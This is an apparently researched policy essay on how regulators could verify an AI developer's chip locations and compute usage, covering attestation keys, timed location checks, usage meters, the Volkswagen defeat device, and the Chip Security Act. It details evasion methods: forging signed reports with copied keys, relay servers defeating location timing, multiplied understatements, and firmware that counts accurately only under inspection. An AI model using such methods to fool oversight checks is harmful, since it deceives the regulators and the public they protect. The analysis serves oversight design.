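Most attestation assumes that nobody can get a signing key out of a chip, but academic researchers with physical access to servers have extracted attestation keys from commercial processors, including recent ones with TEEs. An extracted key allows much the same forgeries as a copied device secret.

Processor makers often don't design their products to resist physical attacks, and rely on the data center's guards, locks and cameras to prevent them. That is sensible when the attacker is a thief or a technician acting alone. But when an AI developer runs its own chips, the guards work for the company that might want the key. Its engineers could take a server to a laboratory, work on it for months, ruin a few dozen chips and record them as ordinary failures.

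An AI developer that designs its own chips may not need to physically extract their secrets, since it might have kept copies from the start. Physical extraction matters most when a regulator relies on a chip from another vendor. An AMD or Intel processor beside each TPU would give the regulator a key that the developer never had, but the processor would still be in the developer's building, where the developer could try to extract the key. Requiring chips from two independent vendors, as Apple does, would force the developer to defeat both.

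The damage one extracted key could do depends on the verifier's rules. If the verifier accepts a signature from any genuine processor, one key is enough to forge attestations for a whole data center. If it requires each report to come from a particular registered chip, the developer needs a separate key for every chip it wants to lie about. Falsifying the reports of 10,000 accelerators would then mean extracting up to 10,000 keys, a much larger operation to keep secret. If each host processor attests for eight accelerators, that maximum would fall to 1,250.

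A verifier can revoke a stolen key once it learns of the theft. The vendor might notice if a thief publishes a key or uses it carelessly. But a developer that had extracted a key from its own server would use it only to sign reports that looked normal, so the regulator would probably need an inspector to examine the server.

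## What location and usage reports prove when the operator holds the keys

In a location check, an outsider measures how long a chip takes to reply, whereas a usage report contains only numbers that the chip supplies. A developer with copies of its chips' keys can falsify both, but to fake a location it must still put a machine near the place it claims.

### Timing a signed reply

A landmark server, a computer whose position the verifier knows, times how long the chip takes to sign and return a random number. If the round trip took time t and signals travel no faster than v, the chip's distance d satisfies

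d ≤ v·t/2

because the signal had to go both ways. Signals in optical fiber cover about 200 kilometers in a millisecond, so a 10-millisecond round trip means the chip is at most about 1,000 kilometers away. The speed of light in a vacuum gave a looser limit of 1,500 kilometers. A cautious verifier might still use the looser one for a company that builds its own networks, because radio links and hollow fibers carry signals at nearly the full speed of light.

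A company can delay a chip's reply but cannot make it arrive sooner than the signal can travel. Over ordinary fiber, the round trip between a landmark and a chip 2,000 kilometers away takes at least 20 milliseconds. Extra delay only makes the chip look farther away, and AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* points out that a suspiciously wide range of possible locations would be a warning sign. GPS lacks this protection because a nearby transmitter can imitate the satellites. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, from the AI policy think tank IAPS, found delay-based checks harder to falsify than GPS but much less precise.

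The lack of precision comes from everything besides distance that takes time. Here is an illustration for a chip 50 kilometers from the landmark:

| Source of delay | Round-trip time | Distance it adds to the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Travel in a straight line | 0.5 ms | 50 km |
| Detours in the cable route | 0.3 ms | 30 km |
| Routers and other equipment | 0.4 ms | 40 km |
| Signing the random number | 2.0 ms | 200 km |
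| Total | 3.2 ms | 320 km |

The verifier could time the signing on a sample chip and subtract those 2 milliseconds from the response time. But a company with a copy of the key might sign on a fast server in 0.1 milliseconds, and the 1.9 milliseconds saved would let that server be 190 kilometers farther away than the verifier calculates. Subtracting the signing time is safe only if the verifier knows that the chip itself does the signing.

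Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) estimates that these checks are accurate to about 20 miles (32 kilometers) at best, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). To achieve that accuracy, the verifier would have to know all the other delays to within about a third of a millisecond. Even then, it could not reliably distinguish neighboring data centers, and the check would not show who was using the chip.

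CSET's figure comes from its 2026 work on export controls. Jacob Feldgoise, Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen compared ways of finding exported chips, including inspections in person, by mail and by video, inventory software, GPS and timed replies. Feldgoise told Tavenner in *Should We Track AI Chips?* that they required a method to be verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. Only timed replies and physical inspections met all four criteria. The researchers then simulated more than 10 million scenarios to compare costs, and inspections did not find more diverted chips per dollar than timed replies in any of them.

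That result may not apply to chips a developer operates itself. Exported chips pass through distributors and resellers to many buyers, while a developer's own accelerators are probably in far fewer places, so one inspection could cover tens of thousands of chips. Timed replies would also be less secure, since the company being checked might have copies of the keys. But a regulator that knows the declared sites could put a landmark server beside each building, which would remove most of the delay from distance and indirect cable routes.

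### What the timing locates

Timing checks locate whatever holds the key. Suppose a company secretly moves 1,000 accelerators from a declared site in Iowa to a building 1,500 kilometers away and leaves a server in Iowa to receive the random numbers. If each key exists only inside its accelerator, the server has to forward the numbers to the new building, which adds at least 15 milliseconds to each reply. A landmark server in Iowa would easily detect the delay.

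If the company kept copies of the keys, the server in Iowa can sign the random numbers itself. The replies arrive on time with valid signatures, and the regulator concludes that 1,000 accelerators are in Iowa. Better clocks and more landmark servers would not help, because the measurement correctly locates the server that holds the keys.

The company may not need copies of the key if it is stored in a separate security chip, such as a Google Titan chip beside an accelerator. The company could leave the security chips in Iowa and move only the accelerators, using substitute chips to start them up. A key inside the accelerator's own silicon is therefore much better for location checks.

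The landmark servers also have to belong to someone other than the company, because the company could make its own servers report any delay it wanted. A landmark server can only query chips it has a record of, so IAPS suggests combining location checks with a central registry of chips.

### Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence

Nvidia already offers a location check in which it is the verifier and its customers are the operators. The software, announced in December 2025, is an optional program for monitoring a fleet of GPUs. It times communication with Nvidia's servers and is about as accurate as other internet-based location services, according to The Standard's *Nvidia builds location verification tech that could help fight chip smuggling*. That is accurate enough to suggest which country a chip is in.

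The program, now called Fleet Intelligence, covers more than 100,000 GPUs. On November 30, 2026, Nvidia said it would require Fleet Intelligence for "neoclouds" (companies whose main business is renting out GPUs) outside the United States, but it gave no start date. These companies can use the program to verify the identity and location of their chips during audits by US export-control officials.

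In March, a trade association to which Nvidia belongs publicly called the tracking rules in the proposed Chip Security Act "potentially infeasible". But *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Was Feasible* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that Bill Foster, a congressman who co-sponsored the bill, said Nvidia's representatives had privately told him the company could do the tracking.

Fleet Intelligence combines the location estimate with attestation of the GPU's firmware and configuration. According to Nvidia, Nvidia's root of trust certifies the signing key, and Nvidia's service checks the evidence against Nvidia's reference values. The service returns a pass or a fail, once a day or whenever the customer asks.

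Only Nvidia's two newest generations, Blackwell and Vera Rubin, support attestation. The program can monitor the older Hopper chips, such as the H100, but cannot verify them in this way.

Customers also sort their machines into "compute zones", such as data centers or countries, according to Nvidia's *Fleet Intelligence User Guide*. A zone only records where the customer says a machine is. The delay and the signature are better evidence, because a neocloud would need a key that Nvidia never gave it to lie about a Blackwell GPU. Voltgrid News reports that a well-resourced adversary could still make a chip appear to be in a permitted place. Nvidia also still checks on chips at customers' sites.

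If a developer built the same system for its own accelerators, it would control every step, including the servers that time the replies. The system would no longer guarantee that the developer could not sign for a chip it had moved or altered. It would still help the developer find stolen chips and faulty configurations.

Nvidia is itself in this position for some chips, because it operates hundreds of thousands of GPUs in its own cloud service, DGX Cloud. If it used Fleet Intelligence to report on those GPUs to a regulator, it would be vouching for itself, even though the software and chips would be the same ones its customers use.

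Fleet Intelligence also collects figures on how busy the GPUs are and how much power they draw. The signatures that Nvidia describes cover the chip's configuration but not these figures, so a regulator who wanted to rely on them as a usage report would need a proper meter.

### What a meter could count

A meter might count any of four quantities, and each leaves something out.

| Quantity | What the meter adds up | What the total does not reveal |
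|---|---|---|
| Chip-hours | The hours for which each chip was running | How hard the chips were working |
| Operations | The additions and multiplications that the circuits performed | Which model they were for |
| Data moved | The bytes sent between chips, or between a chip and its memory | How much calculation the chips did with each byte |
| Energy | The electricity that the chips used | How much calculation they did with it |

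Operations are closest to what the law covers, but chip-hours are easier to count. To convert chip-hours into operations, a regulator needs the chip's peak speed and its utilization, which is the share of that speed the chip achieves. Peak speed depends on the number format. Many accelerators can do about twice as many operations a second on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit ones, so the company could choose the 16-bit figure and roughly halve its apparent usage.

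Even a perfect count of operations does not show whether a company has crossed a legal threshold. The EU's threshold of 10^25 operations applies to each model, while a meter counts everything the chip does. A total of 3 × 10^25 could come from training one large model, training four smaller ones that each stay under the threshold, or answering customers' questions.

Other measurements can help distinguish these cases. Ansari describes classifiers that identified AI training with 95% accuracy across ten model designs, working from power draw, network traffic and how busy the processors and memory were. But nobody has systematically tested them against an operator who disguises training. A company that writes its own firmware could also change the measurements before they reached the classifier.

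Ansari would start with chips' existing counters for cooperative providers. For stronger assurance, he favors using a separate processor, inside a tamper-proof enclosure, to monitor everything entering and leaving the AI chip. This could isolate the meter from a developer's firmware, provided the developer did not also control the separate processor. Nobody has yet established how much it would slow the AI chip.

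### Ten thousand chips for 90 days

Consider a fleet of 10,000 chips, each with a peak speed of 10^15 operations a second, running at 40% utilization for 90 days. There are 86,400 seconds in a day, so the total is

10,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 90 × 86,400 ≈ 3.1 × 10^25 operations

or about three times the EU's threshold. The company could understate any of the factors:

| What the company reports | Total the regulator calculates |
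|---|---|
| The truth | 3.11 × 10^25 |
| A peak speed of 5 × 10^14 | 1.56 × 10^25 |
| A utilization of 30% | 2.33 × 10^25 |
| Only 8,000 of the chips | 2.49 × 10^25 |
| Only 81 of the 90 days | 2.80 × 10^25 |
| All four understatements | 0.84 × 10^25 |

No single understatement brings the total below 10^25, but together they do, because the errors multiply. The company could present each one as an honest mistake, saying that it quoted the speed for a different number format, averaged utilization over a quiet week, overlooked a new building and lost nine days of reports in a software failure.

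A chip's peak speed is the hardest thing to lie about. Companies advertise the speed of the chips they sell or rent, and customers can measure it. For chips that nobody outside the company uses, a regulator could time a known calculation on a random sample. This works as long as the chips run the test as fast as they run real work.

The regulator could avoid relying on reported utilization by assuming that every chip ran at full speed the whole time. That gives 7.8 × 10^25 operations, which is a safe upper limit for the registered chips but 2.5 times the true figure. A small company could use this limit to show that it could not have reached the threshold. For a large fleet, the limit would nearly always be above the threshold, so the regulator would need a real count of operations.

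Even a perfect meter would not reveal unregistered chips. Baker and colleagues treat finding hidden data centers as a separate task from accounting for known ones.

### Missing reports

An operator gains much less from losing reports if the chip's counter never resets. Each chip in the example performs about 3.46 × 10^19 operations a day, so its counter would read 1.04 × 10^21 after day 30 and 1.35 × 10^21 after day 39. If the reports between those two readings went missing, the regulator could subtract the first reading from the second and find that the chip performed about 3.1 × 10^20 operations over those nine days.

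The counter must keep its value when the chip loses power, and the firmware must not be able to lower it. A circuit could, for example, blow a fuse after every 10^20 operations, or about once every three days. At this pace, a chip would need about 630 fuses for five years of work. The regulator could not see operations performed since the last fuse blew, but across 10,000 chips these would add up to less than 10^24, about 3% of the 90-day total.

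A series of reports can also stop. The company might say that a chip broke on day 50 and that nobody can read its counter. The regulator could then ask to see the broken chip and assume that it ran at full speed until someone handed it over, which would give the company a good reason not to lose its reports. If the regulator applied that rule to the nine missing days for the whole fleet, it would add 0.78 × 10^25 operations, two and a half times what the chips really did.

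Sequence numbers show the regulator when a report is missing. The chip gives each report a number one higher than the last, so a regulator who has numbers 41, 42 and 44 knows the chip also signed report 43. The running counter would still give the correct total, but report 43 might have shown that the company did most of its work in one week, which would suggest a single large training run. As with the counter, firmware must not be able to set the number back.

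Random challenges make it harder to run doctored firmware between scheduled reports. If a company does this for one hour a day, and the regulator queries each chip once a day at a random time, the chance of catching a particular chip is 1 in 24 on the first day and about 98% over 90 days. If the company did it on the whole fleet, the regulator would almost certainly notice on the first day. The reply deadline has to be shorter than the time the chip needs to restart. Otherwise, the company could wait for the challenge, switch back to the approved firmware and answer normally.

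All these measures fail if the company has copies of the device secrets. A server could then forge reports for every chip, with counters that rise smoothly, no missing numbers and a prompt answer to every challenge. The real chips would keep counting, but nobody outside the company would see their reports.

An inspector could still detect false usage reports by going to the data center. As in the search for false keys, the inspector would disconnect a chip from the network, then compare its counter with the last reported total. If the chip showed 3.1 × 10^21 operations and the reports listed 0.8 × 10^21, the company would have to explain the difference. But this works only if the counter is accurate and the firmware reports it correctly, and a company that signs the firmware could make the chip show the inspector the lower number too.

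### Which claims survive

An operator that holds the firmware key can also undermine a location check, even if no device secret leaves a chip. If firmware can read the signing key it gets under DICE, a doctored version could send that key to a server at the declared site, which could then answer in the chip's place. Hardware can prevent this by letting the firmware use the key without reading it.

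The table covers cases where the regulator runs the verifier and the landmark servers, nobody has rigged the hardware, and no inspector visits. "Device keys" means the company has copies of the chips' secrets while outsiders control the firmware. "Firmware key" means the company signs the firmware and chooses the reference values, but the device secrets exist only inside the chips. If outsiders approved the reference values instead, the company could run doctored firmware only between checks.

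| Claim | Company holds neither | Device keys | Firmware key | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Something with this chip's key was within the calculated distance | Survives | Survives | Survives | Survives |
| The chip itself was within that distance | Survives, if the key is inside the accelerator | Fails | Survives only if firmware cannot read the signing key | Fails |
| The chip started with the firmware whose hash it reported | Survives | Fails | Survives, but the firmware may be dishonest | Fails |
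| The chip performed the reported number of operations | Survives | Fails | Survives only if hardware writes the total into the signed report | Fails |
| The chip has signed no reports that the regulator did not receive | Survives | Fails | Survives only if hardware numbers the reports | Fails |
| The company has registered all its chips | Unproven | Unproven | Unproven | Unproven |

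## Self-certification and the emissions defeat-device cases

If a company holds both its chips' device secrets and the firmware key, a regulator has little to rely on except the company's word. Governments often accept a company's word and threaten to punish it for lying. Car emissions are the best-studied example of how this can fail. Volkswagen built the cars, configured their engine software, and knew exactly how regulators would test them.

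Emissions tests take place on a chassis dynamometer, whose rollers let a car drive in place. In the United States, manufacturers run most certification tests themselves, and the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) repeats some of them. The driver follows a published schedule of speeds, which in the main American city test lasts 1,877 seconds and covers 17.77 kilometers. The fixed schedule makes results comparable, but it also lets manufacturers predict what a car's sensors will detect during a test.

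### How the engine recognized a test

A defeat device is hardware or software that weakens a car's pollution controls in normal driving. Volkswagen had a practical reason to want one. Feeding exhaust back into a diesel engine reduces nitrogen oxides but produces more soot, which wears out the particulate filter. According to a complaint by New York's attorney general, the filter would have lasted only 50,000 miles in normal use, while the rules required 120,000.

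Contag, Li and colleagues, in *How They Did It* (2017), reconstructed the device from the engine computer's firmware and its technical documentation. The documentation calls the central variable the "acoustic condition", as if it concerned engine noise. In later versions, it worked like this:

1. When the engine starts, the software checks the air pressure and the temperatures of the coolant, fuel and oil. If they are within limits that almost any start would meet, it assumes that a test is under way.
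2. It measures how far the car has gone and how much time has passed since the car first exceeded a set speed.
3. It compares the distance with the minimum and maximum for up to seven driving profiles, several of which closely match official tests.
4. If the distance is outside the limits for a profile, the software rules out that profile for the rest of the trip.
5. Once it has ruled out every profile, it switches the engine to its road settings, which can change the fuel injection and recirculate less exhaust.

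Suppose a profile allows between 5 and 6.5 kilometers after 600 seconds. A driver who has covered 12 kilometers on a highway by then cannot be following that test. A driver in slow city traffic might match the profile for a while, and the car would stay clean for longer. That mistake was acceptable because the software only had to avoid switching to the road settings during a real test.

Simpler defeat devices also work. From 1991 to 1995, General Motors had Cadillacs switch to a dirtier fuel mixture when the air conditioning was on, because official tests took place with it off. Contag and colleagues also found a timer in the Fiat 500X that made the software clean the car's nitrogen oxide trap less often after 1,600 seconds (a little under 27 minutes). Fiat Chrysler had said in February 2016 that its diesels had no mechanism for detecting a laboratory test, and it had not acknowledged a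 defeat device when the study came out.

US rules require a manufacturer to declare any device that changes how its emission controls work, and Volkswagen did not declare its devices, according to *Imposing Regulation on Advanced Algorithms* (2020). The regulator therefore depended on the company for most of the test results and for the list of such devices.

### Three diesel cars on the road

The International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), a research organization, started the study that exposed Volkswagen. According to a timeline from CAFEE (2019), West Virginia University's engine research center, the ICCT wanted to show European lawmakers that diesels sold in the United States could achieve low nitrogen oxide emissions. Carder, Besch and colleagues (2016) recalled that the university proposed a study with several options for about $194,000 and received $69,387.

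Besch, Thiruvengadam and Kappanna (2014) tested a Volkswagen Jetta, a Volkswagen Passat and a BMW X5 in the spring of 2013. A portable system in each car measured pollutant concentrations and exhaust flow. Multiplying the two gives the mass of pollution, and dividing that by the distance driven gives grams per kilometer, which can be compared with the legal limit.

The researchers drove set routes around California's cities. They also took one car on a trip of nearly 4,000 kilometers, mostly on highways between California and Washington State, according to ICCT's *In-use emissions testing of light-duty diesel vehicles in the U.S*. They tested two of the cars on a dynamometer at a laboratory of the California Air Resources Board, the state's regulator.

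WVU Today's *WVU study found elevated levels of emissions from Volkswagen vehicles* (2015) reports that one Volkswagen emitted 15 to 35 times as much nitrogen oxide on the road as the EPA standard allowed, and the other emitted 5 to 20 times as much. Both met the standard on the dynamometer. The BMW generally met it on the road too, which suggested that the equipment worked and that a clean diesel was possible.

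The researchers did not examine the software, and their results did not prove cheating. A fault or unusual driving conditions might have caused the high emissions, and Volkswagen gave regulators explanations of this kind for more than a year.

### Recall, admission and penalties

The university submitted its report in May 2014, and that December Volkswagen announced a voluntary recall to fix the cars. In the same month, while California was investigating, the company released Passat firmware that made its test detection more precise. Contag and colleagues found that the new firmware also checked the angle of the steering wheel, which a driver doesn't need to turn during a dynamometer test.

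California's regulator tested the recalled cars again and found that their emissions were still too high. The EPA and California then refused to approve Volkswagen's 2016 diesels until the company explained the high emissions. On September 3, 2015, almost 16 months after the university's report, Volkswagen's engineers admitted that they had used a defeat device. The EPA made the case public on September 18.

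In January 2017, Volkswagen agreed to plead guilty to US criminal charges and pay $4.3 billion in criminal and civil penalties. It had already agreed to settle for up to $14.7 billion, mostly to buy back or repair cars and compensate their owners. US courts sent two of its employees to prison. The penalties alone came to about $7,300 for each of the roughly 590,000 US cars involved. General Motors had paid an $11 million fine for about 470,000 Cadillacs, or $23 per car, though it also had to recall them.

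### The search through 926 firmware images

Road tests had shown what the cars emitted, but finding out how many models contained the device meant searching their firmware. Contag and colleagues collected 926 firmware images, mainly from Volkswagen's official portal for repair shops and from car enthusiasts who modify their engines. They wrote a program to find code that looked up two distances for the same moment and checked whether the distance the car had driven was between them. The program then compared these limits with known emissions tests.

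It found a potential defeat device in 406 images, or 44%, from about eight years. In at least 268 of those, the acoustic condition was connected to the exhaust recirculation system, and in 247 it changed the settings. Most of the sample came from Volkswagen's own brands, so the 44% does not apply to cars in general.

The search was at least a hundred times faster than testing each car on a dynamometer, but the researchers had to know what they were looking for. They found no sign of Volkswagen's device in the Fiat and discovered the timer only by studying how the software decided when to clean the trap.

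They also found strong evidence that the supplier, Bosch, created both devices. Bosch wrote the code, while the carmakers set constants such as the time limit and the distance curves. Someone who read only the code could see a timer but would not know whether it stopped after 27 minutes or never.

### Checks on cars in use

Kirill Levchenko, a co-author of the study, said in a UC San Diego news release that "dynamometer testing is just not enough anymore." European officials were already working on road tests when the scandal broke. A study by the ICCT (2014) combined measurements from 15 diesel cars over 97 trips and found that their nitrogen oxide emissions averaged about seven times the European limit.

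Many carmakers besides Volkswagen sold cars that emitted more on the road than in the laboratory. Across 11 major markets, light diesel vehicles that had passed laboratory tests emitted an average of 2.3 times the limit in real use, according to the ICCT (2017). Some of this excess was probably legal, because the rules were written around a laboratory test and allowed cars to emit more outside it.

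The European Union began requiring road tests for new car models in September 2017, at first allowing them to emit up to 2.1 times the laboratory limit. Since 2020, the European Commission has also been able to test cars already on the market and fine a manufacturer up to €30,000 for each car that breaks the rules.

The rules seem to have helped. Roadside sensors in several European cities later measured much lower nitrogen oxide emissions from diesels approved under the road tests than from slightly older ones. But better catalysts and public anger over the scandal may explain some of the improvement. Many older cars remained on the road. In the ICCT's *Reassessment of excess NOx from European diesel cars*, about 42% of 1,400 official tests under controlled conditions showed "extreme" emissions, which the ICCT considers almost certain evidence of a prohibited device.

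A road test has its own permitted ranges of temperature and driving style, so software could recognize it too. ICCT's *VW defeat devices* (2019) therefore calls for enforcement tests outside the official approval process. It cites two Mercedes models whose emissions rose when researchers changed the conditions of the standard test. Researchers in Germany also monitored an Audi A7 in ordinary driving. They suspected a defeat device, and Audi later confirmed it, according to Maximilian Köhl of Saarland University in *Explainable Software for Cyber-Physical Systems (ES4CPS)* (2019).

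### A meter that recognizes an inspector

A chip's usage meter could contain a defeat device too. An inspector would probably disconnect the chip from the network, run a calculation with a known number of operations for a few minutes, and compare that number with the meter's count. The firmware could count every operation while the network is disconnected and only half of them at other times. It could also use a timer like Fiat's and count accurately only for the first half hour after each restart.

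Attestation would not necessarily expose a defeat device. Volkswagen's cars ran the same software in the laboratory as on the road, so the hashes would have matched. Bosch's division of labor with Volkswagen also shows why outside signers would have to approve the firmware's settings as well as its code, and why the reference values would have to cover both.

*Facets of Software Doping* (2018) offers a way to look for defeat devices without knowing how they work. If a car's inputs differ only slightly from those in the official test, its emissions should not differ much either. An inspector could apply the same idea to a meter that counts a chip's operations. If the chip performs 4 × 10^14 operations a second, a standard ten-minute test should add 2.4 × 10^17 to the count. The inspector then reconnects the network, changes the calculation a little and runs it for 11 minutes. The count should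 rise by about 2.6 × 10^17. If it rises by only 1.3 × 10^17, something in the changed conditions has affected it.

The more closely the inspector's test resembles real work, the harder it is for the firmware to tell the two apart. The best test would be a real training run whose size the inspector already knew. But the company schedules the work on its own chips, so it could recognize an unusual job before the job reached the firmware.

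The West Virginia researchers did not have this problem, because they needed no permission from Volkswagen. Anyone could buy or rent a Jetta, attach measuring equipment and test it on the road. Besch, Chalagalla and Carder later tested five Fiat Chrysler diesels in the same way, as reported in *On-Road and Chassis Dynamometer Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Passenger Cars*. In a self-operated fleet, the chips and their firmware never leave the owner's buildings, and no repair shop needs a copy of the firmware. An outsider who wants to test a chip has to ask the company, which then knows when and where the test will take place.

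Investigators could also learn something about hundreds of thousands of cars by testing one, because cars across the country ran the same software. But an AI developer could put doctored firmware in one building and keep unaltered firmware in the rest. Attestation to an outside verifier would make that harder, if the developer had no copies of the device secrets.

Exhaust is also easier to measure independently than computation, because a car releases it into the air, while a count of operations exists only inside the chip. The closest equivalent to exhaust is probably the electricity entering the data center, which an outsider can measure without trusting the chip. This would be a much rougher check than a tailpipe reading, because the same amount of electricity can support different amounts of computation.

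Regulators had leverage over Volkswagen because it needed their permission to sell its next cars. A government could gain similar leverage over an AI developer that operates its own chips by attaching conditions to the sale of models trained on them.

### When a penalty deters

Contag and colleagues point out that regulators rely on heavy fines because a test is so unlikely to reveal a defeat device. In the simplest model, a penalty deters a company that cares only about money if

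p × F > G

where p is the chance that the regulator detects and proves the violation, F is the penalty and G is what the company gains by cheating. If hiding a training run saves a company $2 billion and the penalty is $12 billion, the chance of detection must be greater than 2/12, or about 17%.

| Penalty | Detection needed for a gain of $500 million | Detection needed for a gain of $2 billion |
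|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | 50% | No chance is high enough |
| $4.3 billion, as Volkswagen paid | 12% | 47% |
| $12 billion | 4% | 17% |

The second row leaves out what Volkswagen spent on buying back cars, which should count as part of the penalty. Penalties also come years after the gains. Volkswagen's test-recognition software dates from 2007, about eight years before the company admitted to it. If a company discounts future money at 10% a year, a $12 billion penalty eight years from now is worth only $5.6 billion today, and the chance of detection needed to deter cheating rises from 17% to 36%.

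In this model, raising the chance of detection from 2% to 20% deters as much as making the fine ten times larger. Raising the chance of detection is often more practical, because laws usually cap fines and courts hesitate to bankrupt a large employer. The $69,387 study did this cheaply. Independent measurement of a self-operated fleet would cost much more, but would still be cheap compared with the gains in the table.

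The model has a serious weakness because the person who decides to cheat may be a manager trying to meet a deadline, who gets a bonus this year and may have left by the time the company pays. Fines on the company do little to deter such a person. The threat of prison might, but prosecutors would then have to prove who knew about the firmware.

### The US Chip Security Act

The proposed Chip Security Act would in some cases let a company vouch for its own chips. The act is meant to stop the smuggling of exported AI chips. Under the U.S. House of Representatives' *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025), written that July, chips that go abroad would need a "chip security mechanism", which could be any of the following:

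- periodic audits or inventories at the site where the chips are supposed to be
- periodic certifications by a company with headquarters in the United States, or by its subsidiary, that all the chips are accounted for
- location checks that time the chips' replies to a trusted server
- other methods that the Secretary of Commerce finds convincing.

A company can use the certification option only if the Secretary determines that the company "verifiably certifies" that it has continuous and sufficiently secure control of the chips. The company would certify both that its chips are accounted for and that it controls them well enough to know this. The practical value of this requirement would depend on what the Secretary accepted as verifiable.

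Huizenga's (2026) *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, offered in June, keeps this option but calls the certifications "attestations". These are statements by a company, unlike the attestations that chips sign. The company would also have to control how the chips are repaired and disposed of, which closes a gap, since it could otherwise report a smuggled chip as scrap. But the amendment opens the option to other organizations that the Secretary considers reliable.

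Self-certification is reasonable for smuggling because the company's interests and the government's are mostly the same. A US cloud company with a data center in Malaysia does not want its chips stolen, and it would risk its export licenses by selling them to China. It also knows better than anyone which chips are in the building.

They would differ over a report on how much computation the company's own models had used, but the bill does not require such a report. The marked-up draft of 2025 lists "workload verification methods" among the subjects for the government to study. Huizenga's amendment does not mention them, and it exempts all chips inside the United States, where a US developer would probably keep most of the chips it operates itself.

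In the blog post *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, Rehman (2026) objects that the bill calls for "periodic" inspections but does not require them to be random. A company that knew the date could move the evidence beforehand, just as a carmaker can exploit an emissions test that follows a published driving schedule. The Department of Commerce could fix this weakness in its regulations without waiting for Congress. Rehman, who disclaims any legal expertise, also notes that inspections are only one of the options.

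The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the Chip Security Act on March 26, 2026, a week after prosecutors charged a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro with diverting Nvidia processors to China (Bloomberg Law, *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case*, 2026). The vote was 42 to 0, according to The Lobby News' online bill tracker, *Chip Security Act*. By July, senators planned to include it in the annual defense bill, according to *Tech* (2026), an article republished by the Office of Senator Jim Banks.

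Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, endorsed the chip measures on December 3 (Political Wire, *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*, 2026). His was the last approval the sponsors needed to attach them to the defense bill, according to Faisal (2026) in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*. On December 8, a senior House Republican released the bill's text, which runs to more than 4,000 pages. Shepardson and Freifeld (2026) reported in *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions* that it includes new requirements for businesses to track their chips. The House could vote within days, but the bill was not yet law.

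Bill Foster, a co-sponsor, plans to introduce a stricter bill next year that would require a license to operate advanced GPUs, with a check before a chip could connect, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). If the bill also covered chips that companies design for themselves, lawmakers would have to decide who issues the licenses.

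### Audits in Illinois and inspections in Europe

Other laws rely less on a company's own word. Illinois will be the first US state to require large frontier developers to undergo annual independent audits, starting in 2028 (*Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, by the law firm Morrison Foerster, July 2026). An auditor could ask who holds a company's keys and who approved its firmware. But an auditor who saw only the company's records would face the same problem as a regulator who sees only attestation results. The audit would be much stronger if the auditor could choose chips at random and test them.

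The EU's AI Act begins with self-reporting. A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of a model reaching 10^25 operations, or of learning that it will. Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose models itself, restrict their sale and fine a developer up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (The Next Web, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%...*, August 2026). Three percent of a $400 billion turnover is the $12 billion in the earlier table. Three percent of a $30 billion turnover is $900 million, which would not deter a company from cheating to gain $2 billion even if detection were certain.

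The power to restrict sales may therefore matter more than the fine, as it did when the EPA refused to approve Volkswagen's 2016 diesels. But the Commission would first need a reason to doubt the company's figure. The Act lets it request access to a model, including its source code, but this access would reveal little about how many operations went into training if the company had also falsified its records. The Act does not explicitly authorize the Commission to open an accelerator or count the chips in a data center.

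### The case for self-certification

Self-certification is cheap. The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) estimates that the committee's version of the bill would require ten more government employees and cost $12 million through 2031. Ten people can review certificates from many companies and investigate suspicious ones, but they could not regularly count chips in data centers around the world.

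Companies also know their own hardware best. An engineer who works with an accelerator every day can tell a failing counter from a normal one, while an outside inspector might accuse an honest company because of a faulty sensor. Governments would need years to hire enough people with this knowledge, and many of them would come from the companies they inspect. Self-certification also keeps outsiders away from chip designs and cryptographic keys, which makes leaks less likely.

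A signed certificate also makes lying riskier. A company may break no law by leaving out a building the regulator never asked about, but if a named executive has certified that the list of buildings is complete, the omission could be a crime. Executives who might go to prison have a reason to question their engineers carefully before signing.

Fraud usually requires several people to keep quiet. To falsify usage reports for a large fleet of chips, a company might need help from firmware engineers, data-center staff and the people who approve reference values. Suppose 20 employees know about the fraud, and each independently has a 3% chance of reporting it in a given year. The chance that at least one reports it is 1 − 0.97^20, or about 46% a year. Legal protection and rewards for whistleblowers could raise that chance.

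The emissions case suggests that this estimate may be too optimistic. Employees at Volkswagen and Bosch maintained the defeat device for years, until outsiders with measuring equipment exposed it. Colleagues do not decide independently whether to object, because each can see that nobody else has. A name like "acoustic condition" also helps people avoid thinking about what the code is for. A company with copies of its chips' device secrets might need far fewer than 20 people, since a small team could forge the reports.

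Self-certification and independent measurement can also work together. Carmakers still do much of their own testing, and regulators now check some of the cars on the road. An AI developer could likewise report its own usage while inspectors tested a small random sample of chips without warning, so the developer would not know in advance which of its figures they would check.

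## Detecting a bypass that the chip's own designer built in

An inspector who tests accelerators without warning may catch a meter whose firmware counts wrongly. But the company also designed the chip, and it could have built a way around the meter into the circuit itself. Such a bypass would be a hardware Trojan, a hidden function that someone deliberately places in a chip's circuitry. The US Defense Department first discussed the danger publicly in 2005, and researchers have since developed many ways to look for Trojans. Most of these methods check whether a chip differs from a design that the researchers trust. If the designer is the suspect, a chip that matches its design perfectly may still contain a Trojan, because the foundry would have manufactured it as part of the design.

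### A suspect designer

*Analyzing Collusion Threats in the Semiconductor Supply Chain* (Rekhi, Amberiadis and colleagues, 2025), a white paper from the US standards agency NIST, rates the threat from groups of conspirators on a scale from 0 to 10. The rating is 10 if the designer, the manufacturer and the integrator (who combines circuit blocks from several suppliers) insert Trojans together, 8 without the manufacturer, and 6 without the designer. These ratings rank the threats but don't measure how much greater one is than another. The designer is the most dangerous because it knows which inputs almost never occur and can make a Trojan respond only to those. A manufacturer has to fit extra circuitry into a finished layout, where it is easier to find.

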